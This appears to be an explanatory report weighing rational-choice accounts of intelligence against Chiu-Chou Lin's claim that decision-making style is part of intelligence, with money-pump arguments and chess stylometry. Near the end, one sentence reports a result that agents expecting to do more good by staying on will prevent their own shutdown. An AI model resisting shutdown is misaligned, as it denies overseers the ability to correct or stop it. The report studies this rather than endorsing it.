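# Should beliefs and values count in defining intelligence?

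## What the question asks and how rational-choice theory answers it

Definitions of intelligence usually concern how well an agent thinks or acts. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, an animal or a chess program. But what an agent does also depends on its beliefs (what it thinks is true, and how confidently) and its values (what it wants, and how much). Two investors can read the same reports, calculate correctly and still buy different shares, because one expects a recession or has a child starting university next year. The question is whether such beliefs and values are part of how intelligent the investors are, or are inputs, so that intelligence is only a matter of how well each investor chooses given them.

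People who treat beliefs and values as inputs hold that to be intelligent is to choose well by one's own beliefs and goals, whatever these are. This report calls that view the rational-choice account. It has old roots in philosophy and is close to the textbook position in artificial intelligence (AI). Chiu-Chou Lin disagrees in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a doctoral dissertation in computer science, and counts "style" as an essential dimension of intelligence. Decision-making style here means a consistent pattern in how an agent chooses when more than one option would work.

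Three claims are easy to confuse here. The *descriptive claim* is that equally able agents can differ in decision-making style. A rational-choice theorist has no reason to deny it. The *modest claim* is that an agent must have some beliefs and values to be intelligent at all. She has to accept this, because an agent that expects nothing and wants nothing has no better or worse options to choose between. The *strong claim* is that an agent's particular beliefs and values, or the coherence and individuality of its style, are part of how intelligent it is. She rejects this claim, and the dispute is mainly about it.

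If a researcher finds that two players of equal strength open their games differently, her finding supports the descriptive claim but not the strong one. To support the strong claim, she would have to hold the quality of reasoning fixed, vary the beliefs or values, and give a reason to think that the intelligence has changed too.

### Four definitions of AI

In the introduction to their influential textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig sort definitions of AI by two distinctions. The first is whether a definition concerns thought or behaviour. The second is whether it measures a machine against human performance or against an ideal standard, which they call rationality. Combining the two distinctions gives four approaches.

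Researchers who want machines that *think humanly* need a theory of how people think. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early program called the General Problem Solver, wanted more from it than correct solutions, so they compared its reasoning steps with those of human subjects working on the same problems. The classic standard for *acting humanly* is Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if an interrogator who puts written questions to it cannot tell whether the answers come from a person or a computer. *Thinking rationally* means drawing correct inferences, a project that goes back to Aristotle's syllogisms. *Acting rationally* means doing whatever achieves the best outcome or, when the outcome is uncertain, the best expected outcome.

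Russell and Norvig chose acting rationally for two reasons. First, it covers more than correct inference. A man who jerks his hand off a hot stove acts rationally without inferring anything, and an agent must sometimes act when no action is provably right. Second, the standard of rationality is mathematically well defined and completely general, so researchers can derive designs that provably meet it. Human behaviour does not provide such a standard because it is adapted to one particular environment. Russell and Norvig draw a comparison with flight, which the Wright brothers achieved after they stopped imitating birds and began using wind tunnels. Lin, who thinks the field relies too heavily on rational decision-making, agrees that acting rationally is the easiest of the four to express mathematically.

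Ease of formalisation is a good reason to build a research programme on a definition. It is a weaker reason to think that the definition captures everything that intelligence is, and Russell and Norvig are fairly careful here: they call perfect rationality a working hypothesis and a good starting point for analysis. Russell on his own went further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, he recast the question "What is AI?" in a paper of 1997 as "What is intelligence?", and answered by identifying intelligence with rationality. In symbols, the perfectly rational agent is

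$$f_{opt} = \arg\max_f V(f, E, U)$$

Here *f* is a rule that turns everything the agent has perceived into an action, *E* is the class of environments it may have to act in, and *U* is a performance measure that scores the course of events the agent's actions bring about. *V* is the expected score of *f*, and the formula picks out the rule for which *V* is highest.

Nobody can build such an agent for most tasks. A programmer can write an algorithm for unbeatable chess in a few lines, but no computer could finish running it. Russell therefore proposed a more practical standard, bounded optimality, under which the best agent is the best program a given machine can run with its limited time and memory. This changes which rules are compared, but *U* is still given in advance, and no part of the formula ranks one *U* above another. Russell and Norvig (1995) acknowledged this gap in the first edition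 of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. They said the right action is the one that makes the agent most successful, and added that this leaves the problem of how and when to evaluate success.

In Russell's formula, the performance measure *U* belongs to whoever is judging the agent, typically its designer, whereas in the theory of rational choice that economists and philosophers use, it belongs to the agent. The two standards coincide if a designer has built a chess program whose goal is checkmate, but they differ if an agent pursues its own ends brilliantly and its judge cares about something else. As this report uses the term, the rational-choice account means judging an agent by its own standard.

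### Expected utility

"Best expected outcome" needs a definition, and decision theory has one. Suppose that an option *L* can lead to several outcomes, *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Let *u* be a utility function, which is to say a set of numbers that represent how strongly the agent prefers each outcome. The expected utility of the option is then

$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

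The orthodox rule is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses a choice of holidays to show where the numbers come from. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That ordering does not show whether she likes Bangkok nearly as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until she likes the lottery as much as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75, because ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the scale represents the same preferences.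 Because the endpoints are arbitrary, the numbers cannot be used to compare people. Two travellers can have identical scales even if one is overjoyed by Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

This procedure assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility, which is the very thing a sceptic would question. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, found a way to do without the assumption. They started from her preferences among lotteries and asked what those preferences must be like for the formula to fit. Four conditions, or axioms, are enough:

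- *Completeness.* Given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If she likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, then she likes C at least as well as A.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in her preferences, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence.* If she likes B at least as well as A, then she likes a lottery with B as one of its prizes at least as well as the same lottery with A in B's place.

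The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". A collector might be willing to swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefer A to C and so pay a little to get A back. She ends with what she had at the start, minus the money, and a dealer can repeat the trades. Continuity implies that someone who prefers ten dollars to nothing would accept some small enough chance of dying to get it. Many people say they would accept no such chance, but the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small risk of death. The defence of independence is that whatever two lotteries have in common cannot be a reason to prefer one to the other. If a guest likes tea at least as well as coffee, he should like a coin toss between tea and water at least as well as one between coffee and water, since the water is the same in both. Independence is also the axiom that sensible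 people most famously violate, in choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The agent's preferences only have to be consistent enough for an observer to describe them this way; the agent need not calculate anything or have numbers in its head. The theorem also does not specify which things are worth wanting.

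Lotteries come with their probabilities printed on the ticket, and most decisions do not. The encyclopedia's example is a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit when everything depends on the weather. She may have statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to this particular day. Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954 (the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched something similar in 1926). Savage's options are acts, and each act assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. Going out without an umbrella, for instance, assigns a very comfortable stroll to dry weather and a miserable one to rain. The formula becomes

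$$U(f) = \sum_i u(f(s_i)) \, P(s_i)$$

where *f*(*s*ᵢ) is the outcome of act *f* in state *s*ᵢ. The new element is *P*. It stands for the agent's own degrees of belief about which state is the actual one, and Savage showed how to recover it from preferences. Offer someone a prize if a coin lands heads, or the same prize if it lands tails. If she strictly prefers to bet on heads, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage's axioms, one of which does much the same work as independence, guarantee that a whole pattern of such preferences fixes a single probability function, together with a utility function that is again unique up to zero and unit.

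Some philosophers doubt that the functions recovered in this way must be the agent's real beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes that an agent's preferences might fit the axioms yet bear little relation to what it actually thinks, but adds that real beliefs and desires are still the best explanation of the fit. The doubt matters whenever someone tries to infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour.

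### Coherence without content

Together, these results give a standard for how an agent's attitudes should fit with one another. The agent's preferences must not form a cycle, and its degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. When it learns something for certain, its new degrees of belief should equal its old ones conditional on what it learned, a rule called conditionalisation. It should also look for more evidence whenever that evidence is free and might affect the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "minimal account of rationality" because it sets aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. Someone who would give up a career for a complete set of tram tickets can therefore meet the standard, as can someone who starts out nearly certain that it will snow in July.

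Critics argue that redescribing an agent's options can undermine the theory. The collector whose preferences among A, B and C form a circle can say that "A when the alternative was C" is a different option from "A when the alternative was B". Under that description, her preferences are no longer circular. If every apparent mistake can be removed this way, no agent ever breaks the rules, and the rules set no standard. Some decision theorists respond by limiting which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about. Others accept the conclusion and use expected utility to describe what agents believe and want, rather than to evaluate them.

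If intelligence is defined as choosing well, expected utility theory can't merely describe choices, because an agent can choose well only if it can also choose badly. The definition therefore needs limits on which differences between options can justify a preference. These limits bring some judgement about content into a theory that was supposed to concern only structure, so it is safer to call the content of preferences *almost* free. The concession is small, because ruling out a difference in wording as a reason for preference is a much weaker judgement than ruling that one goal is more intelligent than another.

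### Reason and the passions

The idea that rationality doesn't dictate values is much older than the mathematics of rational choice. Russell and Norvig quote Aristotle's remark that "We deliberate not about ends, but about means". A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Still, for most of the history of philosophy, the prevailing view was that reason and passion compete and reason ought to win. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a commentary on the section of the same name in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), G. J. Mattey traces this view back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates.

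In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, David Hume argued that reason and passion cannot conflict. Reasoning, he said, either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or finds out what causes what. Neither moves people to act unless they already care about something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debt and go to market; if he were indifferent to both, the sum would not move him to act. Since reason cannot produce an impulse of its own, Hume concluded, it cannot oppose one either, so it "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

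Hume's second argument for this was that a passion (his word for desires as well as emotions) cannot conflict with reason because it cannot be false. Only things that represent the world, such as judgements, can be true or false, and a passion represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. He allowed that a desire could be called unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. In both cases the fault lies in the judgement. Without such a fault, even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger is not contrary to reason.

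Hume noticed that some desires, such as benevolence and the love of life, are calm, and that people mistake them for reason because they disturb the mind so little. He thought strength of mind was the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones. If he was right, some of what passes for superior reasoning is temperament. A patient saver, for example, may simply have different and calmer desires than a spendthrift.

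Hume exempted only the passions from judgment by reason. He held that beliefs can be false, and that a false belief is a defect of the understanding. Savage's axioms are more lenient, excluding incoherent degrees of belief but placing almost no restriction on which coherent ones an agent starts with. A defender of the strong claim therefore has to argue separately for beliefs and for values. The case for beliefs looks easier, because beliefs can at least be true or false.

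### Three drivers

A small example shows both kinds of difference. Ann, Ben and Cara each have to drive to the same town. The motorway takes 20 minutes if it is clear and 60 if there is a jam. A side road always takes 26.

Ann puts the chance of a jam at 0.1 and wants the shortest journey on average. She expects the motorway to take 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes on average, compared with 26 for the side road, so she takes the motorway. Ben also puts the chance of a jam at 0.1, but he cares only about arriving within 30 minutes. If his utility is 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late, the motorway has an expected utility of 0.9 and the side road 1, so he takes the side road. Cara wants the shortest journey on average, as Ann does, but puts the chance of a jam at 0.2. Her average for the motorway is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 28 minutes, so she also takes the side road.

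| Driver | Chance of a jam | Aim | Motorway | Side road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1 | Shortest average time | 24 minutes | 26 minutes | Motorway |
| Ben | 0.1 | Arrive within 30 minutes | 90% chance of success | Certain success | Side road |
| Cara | 0.2 | Shortest average time | 28 minutes | 26 minutes | Side road |

All three reason correctly, so on the rational-choice account nothing in these choices makes one of them more intelligent than another. A driver who shared Ann's belief and aim but took the side road would do worse. If the three keep choosing this way every morning, they also support the descriptive claim, since each chooses consistently but differently from the others.

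Anyone defending the strong claim here would have to say that Ben's deadline or Cara's more pessimistic estimate makes them more or less intelligent than Ann. It is hard to see an argument for this in Ben's case, since he just has an appointment. Cara's case is less clear because she and Ann disagree about a matter of fact, so we might suspect that one of them has handled the evidence badly.

Ann and Cara can choose different roads even if they have the same evidence and neither has made an error. Suppose both have watched the same ten mornings, one of which had a jam. They differ in their priors, the probabilities they started with before they saw any evidence. Ann began as if she had already seen ten mornings with one jam, and Cara as if she had seen ten with three. Both update by the same correct rule, which in this simple case means adding the real mornings to the imagined ones. Ann now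 puts the probability of a jam at 2 in 20, or 0.1, and Cara puts it at 4 in 20, or 0.2, so they take different roads.

If they keep watching the traffic, Ann and Cara end up choosing the same road. The two roads have the same average time when the chance of a jam is 0.15. After ninety more mornings with nine more jams, Ann's estimate is 11 in 110, still 0.1, while Cara's has dropped to 13 in 110, or about 0.12. Cara now expects the motorway to average a little under 25 minutes, so she switches to it. Ben has watched the same hundred mornings but stays on the side road, because no record of traffic jams has any bearing on whether he should want to arrive on time.

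## Chiu-Chou Lin's proposal to count style as part of intelligence

Lin begins his case for style by arguing that every decision rests in the end on something the agent accepts without further justification. Suppose a friend asks Ben why he has to arrive within 30 minutes. Ben says he has a job interview, and that he wants the job because it would let him work outdoors. If the friend keeps asking why, Ben runs out of reasons after a few more questions. Agents whose reasons stop in different places choose differently, and Lin counts the pattern of their choices as part of their intelligence.

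### From beliefs to style

Lin calls the stopping point a belief, meaning something that an agent accepts as true or useful and that lets it act without more argument. This is broader than belief in the sense of a probability. He compares beliefs to the axioms on which Giuseppe Peano built arithmetic, such as the axiom that every number has a successor. Mathematicians accept these axioms without proof because they need somewhere to begin. Similarly, people choose dinner from a few familiar dishes instead of investigating everything edible. Lin infers that foundational beliefs need not be rational, justified or even correct, because an agent needs some in order to act and even false ones let it do so.

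He also cites Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system contains truths that nobody can prove within it. The argument doesn't depend on this proof, because an agent with limited time has to stop asking for reasons somewhere.

Lin treats value as dependent on belief. A researcher, in his account, starts with a belief, sets up problems that will test it, and finds value in the results that support it. This reverses the usual picture, in which a researcher produces something of value by finding a problem and solving it. Lin also gives the example of Zimbabwe's currency, which became worthless during hyperinflation when the public stopped believing in it. Agents also differ in which beliefs they put first when two beliefs conflict. Lin uses the word "self" for the whole system of beliefs that an agent maintains.

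Style is the last step, and it requires a choice between options that would all work. A chess player can open by advancing the king's pawn or by bringing out a knight, and neither is a mistake. One of her beliefs decides which she plays, and over hundreds of games her choices form a pattern. Lin reserves the word *playstyle* for patterns that appear when an agent acts on something it does not fully control and gets a response. An image generator that picks one pixel after another may have a style but not a playstyle, because nothing responds to its picks.

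A playstyle must also be consistent over time, which means the agent must still endorse its earlier decisions given what it knows now. It can learn and change without losing its playstyle, as long as it doesn't repudiate those decisions. Lin thinks this helps explain why older people find it harder to change their minds, since they have more past decisions to disown.

### Two loops and a formula

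Lin divides an agent's thinking into two loops. In the external loop, the agent perceives its surroundings, acts, sees what happens and adjusts its beliefs. In the internal loop, its beliefs compete with and regulate one another, even without new information. A chess player who keeps losing with a daring opening learns through the external loop that it is risky. In the internal loop, she decides whether to keep playing it by weighing that risk against her preference for exciting games over safe draws. Lin builds on the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described the will as a competition among impulses. Lin thinks an agent without an internal loop would only react to events and have no intentions of its own.

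His formal model describes the agent with four components:

- A *belief state*, *b*, is how things stand as far as the agent can tell. It is a probability distribution over things the agent cannot observe directly.
- An *interpretation function* turns what the agent observes into a belief state. Two players can look at the same board and read it differently.
- A *subjective transition function*, τ(*b*′ | *b*, *a*), gives the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that action *a* will take it from *b* to a new belief state *b*′.
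- A *preference function*, PF(*b*′, *b*), gives a number for how desirable *b*′ is from where the agent now stands.

The agent picks the action with the highest expected preference:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{b'} \tau(b' \mid b, a)\, PF(b', b)$$

All three drivers fit this formula. Ann and Cara have the same preference function, which is minus the journey time in minutes, but a jam is more likely under Cara's τ than under Ann's. Ben shares Ann's τ, but his preference function is 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late.

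Lin adds a companion formula for the external loop, which replaces the agent's forecasts with how the environment actually works. Cara wants to save time, and her forecasts favour the side road. But if the true chance of a jam is 0.1, the motorway would save her two minutes on average. Ben should take the side road on either formula. An agent with inaccurate beliefs (τ) therefore does worse by its own preferences, but nothing in the model could make the preference function itself a mistake, however unusual it is.

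Unusually, PF(*b*′, *b*) depends on the agent's present belief state as well as the future one. Lin introduced this dependence because of a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If three voters rank three candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single agent who weighs several considerations can have circular preferences of the same kind. Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that such an agent may be unable to choose, because each option is worse than one of the others. Lin avoids this problem by having the agent compare all its options from its present belief state. Each option gets a number, so at least one option always ranks highest. But he does not require rankings made from different belief states to agree.

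### Someone or something

Lin's last chapter applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks at a human level or better. He expects test scores to become less informative. He thinks differences in what machines prefer will matter more once they give correct answers that people can no longer check. He proposes playstyle as "a foundational criterion for AGI selfhood". In his view, a system that performs well is only functional until it behaves coherently, distinctively and recognisably, which makes it "someone". He also suggests that a soul, in computational terms, is what a playstyle would approach if it kept developing consistently, whether or not the system felt anything.

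Lin describes playstyle as an essential dimension of intelligence, as a criterion of selfhood and, in his conclusion, as an important part of what makes intelligence *meaningful*. These are different claims. Someone could accept that style reveals an agent's values, and that agents with values of their own are more interesting or more like persons, without thinking that they are more intelligent. To get from selfhood to intelligence, Lin needs a further premise, such as that having a point of view of one's own is part of being intelligent. He assumes something like this throughout but does not argue for it.

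Simple cases count against the premise. A chess program that always pushes its rook's pawns as far up the board as they will go has a coherent, distinctive and instantly recognisable style, but a child could beat it. A grandmaster who can imitate anyone else's style is hard to recognise and is no less intelligent for that. Lin allows that one person can have several styles and switch between them deliberately. He also mentions that OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with four preset personalities: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. Switching from Cynic to Nerd changes the manner of the answers, but it is hard to believe that it replaces one self with another or makes the system more or less intelligent.

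The case for counting coherence as part of intelligence is stronger than the case for distinctiveness. Noticing that two aims conflict and deciding which should give way takes thought, and an agent that can't do this may achieve neither. But the rational-choice account already requires coherence, because incoherent agents undermine their own aims, and that reason has nothing to do with individuality.

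### Style as one more input

A rational-choice theorist can accept nearly everything in Lin's formula. If we fix the present state *b* and write *u*(*b*′) for PF(*b*′, *b*), the formula becomes expected utility, with τ giving the probabilities. On this reading, an agent's style is how its beliefs and preferences appear to an observer who watches it maximise for long enough, and its intelligence is still how well it maximises given those beliefs and preferences.

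Lin could reply that the standard theory takes the utility function as given, while his agents form their own values through the internal loop. That would be a real difference, because an agent that works out which of its aims matter most does something Russell's formula leaves out, and might do it well or badly. But Lin gives no equation for how agents form their values. The preference function stays the same while the agent uses it, and the internal loop appears in the mathematics only as maximisation.

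Another problem with the formula is that PF compares belief states. An action that wrongly convinces a player that she has won, such as taking a pill that induces the belief, would therefore score as highly as one that rightly convinces her. Lin probably does not want this consequence. Savage's utilities avoid the problem because they attach to outcomes in the world.

### What counts as a belief

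Much of the argument depends on the word "belief", which Lin uses in several senses. In the comparison with Peano, a belief is like an axiom. In the formal model, a belief state is a probability distribution. Elsewhere he describes preferences as ordered beliefs, meaning commitments to one outcome over another.

Axioms and commitments plausibly need not be correct. A geometer can adopt one set of axioms for flat surfaces and another for curved ones, and someone who resolves to put her family before her career has not made a claim that could be false. Probabilities are different because they should respond to evidence. Cara's estimate of 0.2 was about the traffic, and she lowered it after ninety more mornings of traffic. If Lin's point is that an agent has to start from some estimate, a rational-choice theorist will agree and call that estimate a prior, but will add that an agent who ignores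 the evidence against its prior is reasoning badly.

The claim that values grow out of beliefs has a similar problem. Zimbabweans who refused banknotes no longer expected other people to accept them. That belief, in the ordinary sense of the word, explains why the notes became useless for buying food, but not why people wanted food. Lin writes that things are worthwhile insofar as someone believes they will meet a need or serve a purpose, but then the needs and purposes come first. Early in his first chapter he traces decisions back to needs, desires and goals, and only later gives that role to belief. Hume would have called most of these passions. If "belief" covers passions too, Hume has no reason to deny that values rest on beliefs, but the claim then explains little about where values come from.

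### The all-knowing player

Lin writes that style would be irrelevant if every problem had a single best solution. His example is unrestricted gomoku, a game in which two players try to get five stones in a row. The player who moves first can force a win, and once people know how, the game becomes a test of memory, and players' choices no longer express anything. Chess and Go allow for style because nobody can calculate them to the end.

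Yet Lin also describes an "omniscient optimal style", a policy that maximises value in every possible situation. He takes the Go players' expression *kami no itte*, the move of God, to refer to moments when a human briefly plays that way. In his view, agents make progress towards this ideal. But if greater intelligence brings players closer to one perfect policy, it should also make them more alike, which is odd if style is an essential dimension of intelligence.

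The objection works only where agents agree about what they want. The rules of Go fix the goal, so "optimal" has a clear meaning there. But if one all-knowing player wants to win as quickly as possible and another wants to win beautifully, they will keep playing differently. All-knowing players can also differ when several options are equally good. In noughts and crosses, every opening leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly, so two perfect players can have different favourite openings. Knowledge removes only the differences in style that come from different estimates of which option is better, as with Ann and Cara.

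### The player who bought back her own axe

Lin's agent can make a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start, because rankings from different starting points need not agree. Suppose a player in an online game owns an axe and cares equally about range, damage and speed. The bow beats the axe on range and speed, the cutlass beats the bow on speed and damage, and the axe beats the cutlass on damage and range. She gives a weapon +1 if it beats the one in her hand on two features and −1 if it loses on two, and subtracts 0.1 for every coin she spends.

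| Weapon in hand | Score of axe | Score of bow | Score of cutlass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Bow | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Cutlass | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Each row is a proper ranking with a clear winner, which is all Lin's consistency assumption requires. Suppose a dealer offers her the bow for her axe and one coin. Keeping the axe scores 0 and trading scores 0.9, so she trades. Once she holds the bow, the second row applies, and she trades it and another coin for the cutlass. Once she holds the cutlass, she trades it and a third coin for the axe. She now has the axe she started with and three fewer coins, and the dealer can repeat the cycle.

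This is the collector's money pump again, and whether such stories prove anything is controversial. The classic argument says that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, and that an agent who can be exploited in this way cannot be rational. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, observes that critics have disputed both steps, and that the argument covers only cyclic preferences, though preferences can violate transitivity in other ways. The second point doesn't help Lin's player, because her preferences are cyclic.

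She might escape by looking ahead. According to a forum post entitled *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, the standard pump works only on an agent that treats each choice as its last. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees that the standard version isn't very convincing for this reason. Suppose the player knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the end. She would pay for the axe if she held the cutlass. So if she took the cutlass while holding the bow, she would finish with the axe, which scores −1 from the bow's row, not counting what she would pay. She would stop at the bow instead, having paid one coin for a weapon she ranks above her axe. Lin's formula scores only the next belief state, so he would have to extend it to give his agents this foresight.

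Foresight does not protect everyone with cyclic preferences, because Gustafsson has designed a pump that uses it. Take a second player whose preferences form the same circle and do not depend on what she holds. She always prefers the bow to the axe, the cutlass to the bow and the axe to the cutlass. She owns the axe, and the dealer announces three offers, of which she may accept one:

1. She pays a coin, keeps the axe, and the dealing ends.
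2. She swaps the axe for the cutlass, free.
3. She swaps the axe for the bow, free.

She would take the bow at the third offer, so at the second she is in effect choosing between the cutlass and the bow, and she would take the cutlass. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between paying a coin for the axe and ending up with the cutlass. She pays for her own axe, though she could have kept it for nothing by refusing every offer.

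Lin's player does better here. She holds the axe throughout, so she ranks every outcome from the axe's row, where the bow comes first and the cutlass last. She turns down the first two offers and takes the bow for free. The pump requires a single set of preferences that stays cyclic, and hers are cyclic only when she moves.

A dealer who makes her move can still charge her. He offers to sell her the bow for a coin and then leave her alone. If she refuses, he will offer her the bow for free and, if she takes it, the cutlass for free too. She knows that once she had the bow she would take the cutlass, which is the worst outcome from the axe's row. So if she refuses to pay, she will also turn down the free bow and keep her axe. Paying scores 0.9 and keeping the axe scores 0, so she pays for a bow she could have had for free if she could rely on herself to refuse the cutlass.

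Lin might answer that this is a change of preferences, not an inconsistency. People's tastes shift with their circumstances, and Gustafsson's argument does not apply to such cases because it holds preferences constant. This answer is partly right, but the player foresees the change, pays to protect herself from it, and gets nothing she could not have had for free.

### Does endorsing past choices help?

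Lin's requirement that agents endorse their past decisions might work as a defence, depending on what the player has to endorse. Suppose she looks back at the three trades one at a time. By her own scores, the bow was worth a coin when she had the axe, and so were the cutlass and the axe when their turns came. She therefore endorses each trade, even though the three together left her three coins short.

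Suppose instead that she looks back at the whole sequence of trades. In the axe's row, having the axe and three fewer coins scores −0.3, so she would rather have done nothing. On this reading, the trades violate the requirement. Lin's wording gives this reading some support, since the agent is supposed to judge with its present knowledge, which includes how the trading ended. A player with a memory could refuse the second round. But the requirement applies after the coins are gone, and the formula for choosing an action does not include it.

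To prevent the loss, she would have to make a plan at the start and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, treats it as cooperation between a decision-maker's successive selves and proposes versions that block money pumps and that a computer can carry out. A resolute player takes the free bow and then declines the cutlass, as she planned. But she still prefers the cutlass when she declines it, and Gustafsson rejects resoluteness as a solution. Lin would also have to add resoluteness to his theory, because his agent acts on its present preferences at every step.

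Lin could instead put the history into the belief state, so that "the axe after paying three coins" differs from "the axe". This is the collector's trick of redescribing her options, which Gustafsson and some other theorists would limit. Gustafsson thinks no rational agent would care whether she could have had something else when she got an option.

A cleaner solution would be for Lin to require that PF(*b*′, *b*) = *u*(*b*′) − *u*(*b*) for some single function *u*. The gains and losses around any circle of trades would then add up to zero, so the steps could not all be worth a coin. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) cites a matching result for shoppers, which is that a record of prices and purchases is free of money pumps if and only if some well-behaved utility function makes every purchase the best one available after subtracting its cost. But this solution removes what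 was distinctive about Lin's function. Since *u*(*b*) is the same for every action the agent could take now, it does not affect which action the agent chooses, and the agent just maximises the expected value of *u*.

Other critics of expected utility theory give up a different axiom. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI systems that would not resist being switched off, has proposed agents with incomplete preferences, meaning that they have no preference between some pairs of options. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C but have no preference between A and C. A dealer could offer her a choice between A and C and, if she picked C, charge her a penny to swap it for B and another to swap B for A. But if she knows which offers are coming, she can foresee these trades and take A at the start.

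Thornley has still relied on transitivity. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he showed in 2024 that agents who expect to do more good by staying on will prevent their own shutdown. His assumptions included transitive preferences, preferences that do not vary with the menu of options, and backward induction. Lin's agent has a complete ranking from every starting point, so a defence of incomplete preferences does not help it. Thornley's result does not predict what it would do either, because transitivity between those rankings is not guaranteed.

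### Trust in rationality as a belief

Lin's more general reply to anyone who measures style against rational choice is that trust in rationality is itself a belief. People learn it at school and through rewards and punishments, until it becomes part of their culture. A theorist who treats other people's foundational beliefs as mere inputs therefore relies on a foundational belief of her own.

This is partly right, because no argument could persuade someone who gave no weight to arguments. But it does not make rationality just another taste. When the player pays three coins for her own axe, she ends up worse off by her own scores, and a critic can point this out using only her values. Lin also says that trust in rationality grows as people see that it is useful and that real outcomes confirm it. If so, it is a belief that experience could have overturned, unlike Ben's wish to work outdoors.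 Lin applies the same test to styles, writing that people are unlikely to accept a style as legitimate, however distinctive it is, unless it is effective in some way.

His other answer is that agents with limited knowledge have good reason to value diversity. The Gros Michel was once the world's favourite banana, and Panama disease nearly wiped it out because the plants were genetically uniform. A more varied population would have been better protected against a threat nobody had foreseen. For a single agent, Lin uses the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines and does not know which pays best. If she always plays the machine that has done best so far, she may never discover a better one. A family of algorithms called UCB (for "upper confidence bound") gives extra credit to machines she has seldom tried. Lin describes exploring in this way as admitting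 that one might be wrong. With UCB, the reward she loses by not having played the best machine from the start grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays.

This is his best argument that differences in style have value, and a rational-choice theorist can accept all of it. Exploring is worthwhile because it raises the total that the gambler expects to win, which is the standard the theorist was already using. A population can also benefit when its members act differently. Suppose a treasure is buried under one of two trees, with probability 0.6 for the oak and 0.4 for the elm, and two people have time to dig under one tree each. They find the treasure 60 per cent of the time if both dig under the oak, and every time if one of them digs under the elm instead. A stubborn belief in elms would send one of them there, but so would an agreement to split up, even if both thought the oak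 was more likely. The stubborn belief is useful to the team, but it doesn't make the digger's estimate or her reasoning any better.

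## Players recognised by their moves, and what moves leave hidden

If agents have consistent styles, as Lin holds, an observer should be able to recognise a player from her moves alone. Researchers call this task *behavioural stylometry*, after stylometry, which means identifying the author of an anonymous text from its wording. Chess suits the task because websites store every move of billions of games, and because ratings measure players' strength, so a researcher can check whether equally strong players still play differently.

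### Naming a player from 100 games

In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to identify individual amateurs on the chess website Lichess by their moves. They used blitz games, which give each player three to seven minutes in total. Their training set held almost 64 million games by 16,181 people, whose ratings averaged between 1000 and 2000.

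The method comes from speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings are of the same voice. A neural network turns each move into a list of numbers, using the board just before and after the move. It then combines the moves of a game into one list of 512 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. A player's profile is the average of the points for her games. During training, the network processes 20 games by each of 40 players at a time. Training adjusts the network so that each game's point moves closer to its own player's average and further from the averages of the other 39. Nobody programs the network to detect specific traits such as aggression or caution.

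For the main test, the researchers took 578 players whose games had not been used in training. They built a profile of each player from 100 games and compared it with the profiles of 2,844 candidates, each built from 100 games not in the first set. The nearest profile belonged to the right player 86% of the time. A random guess would be right once in 2,844 tries.

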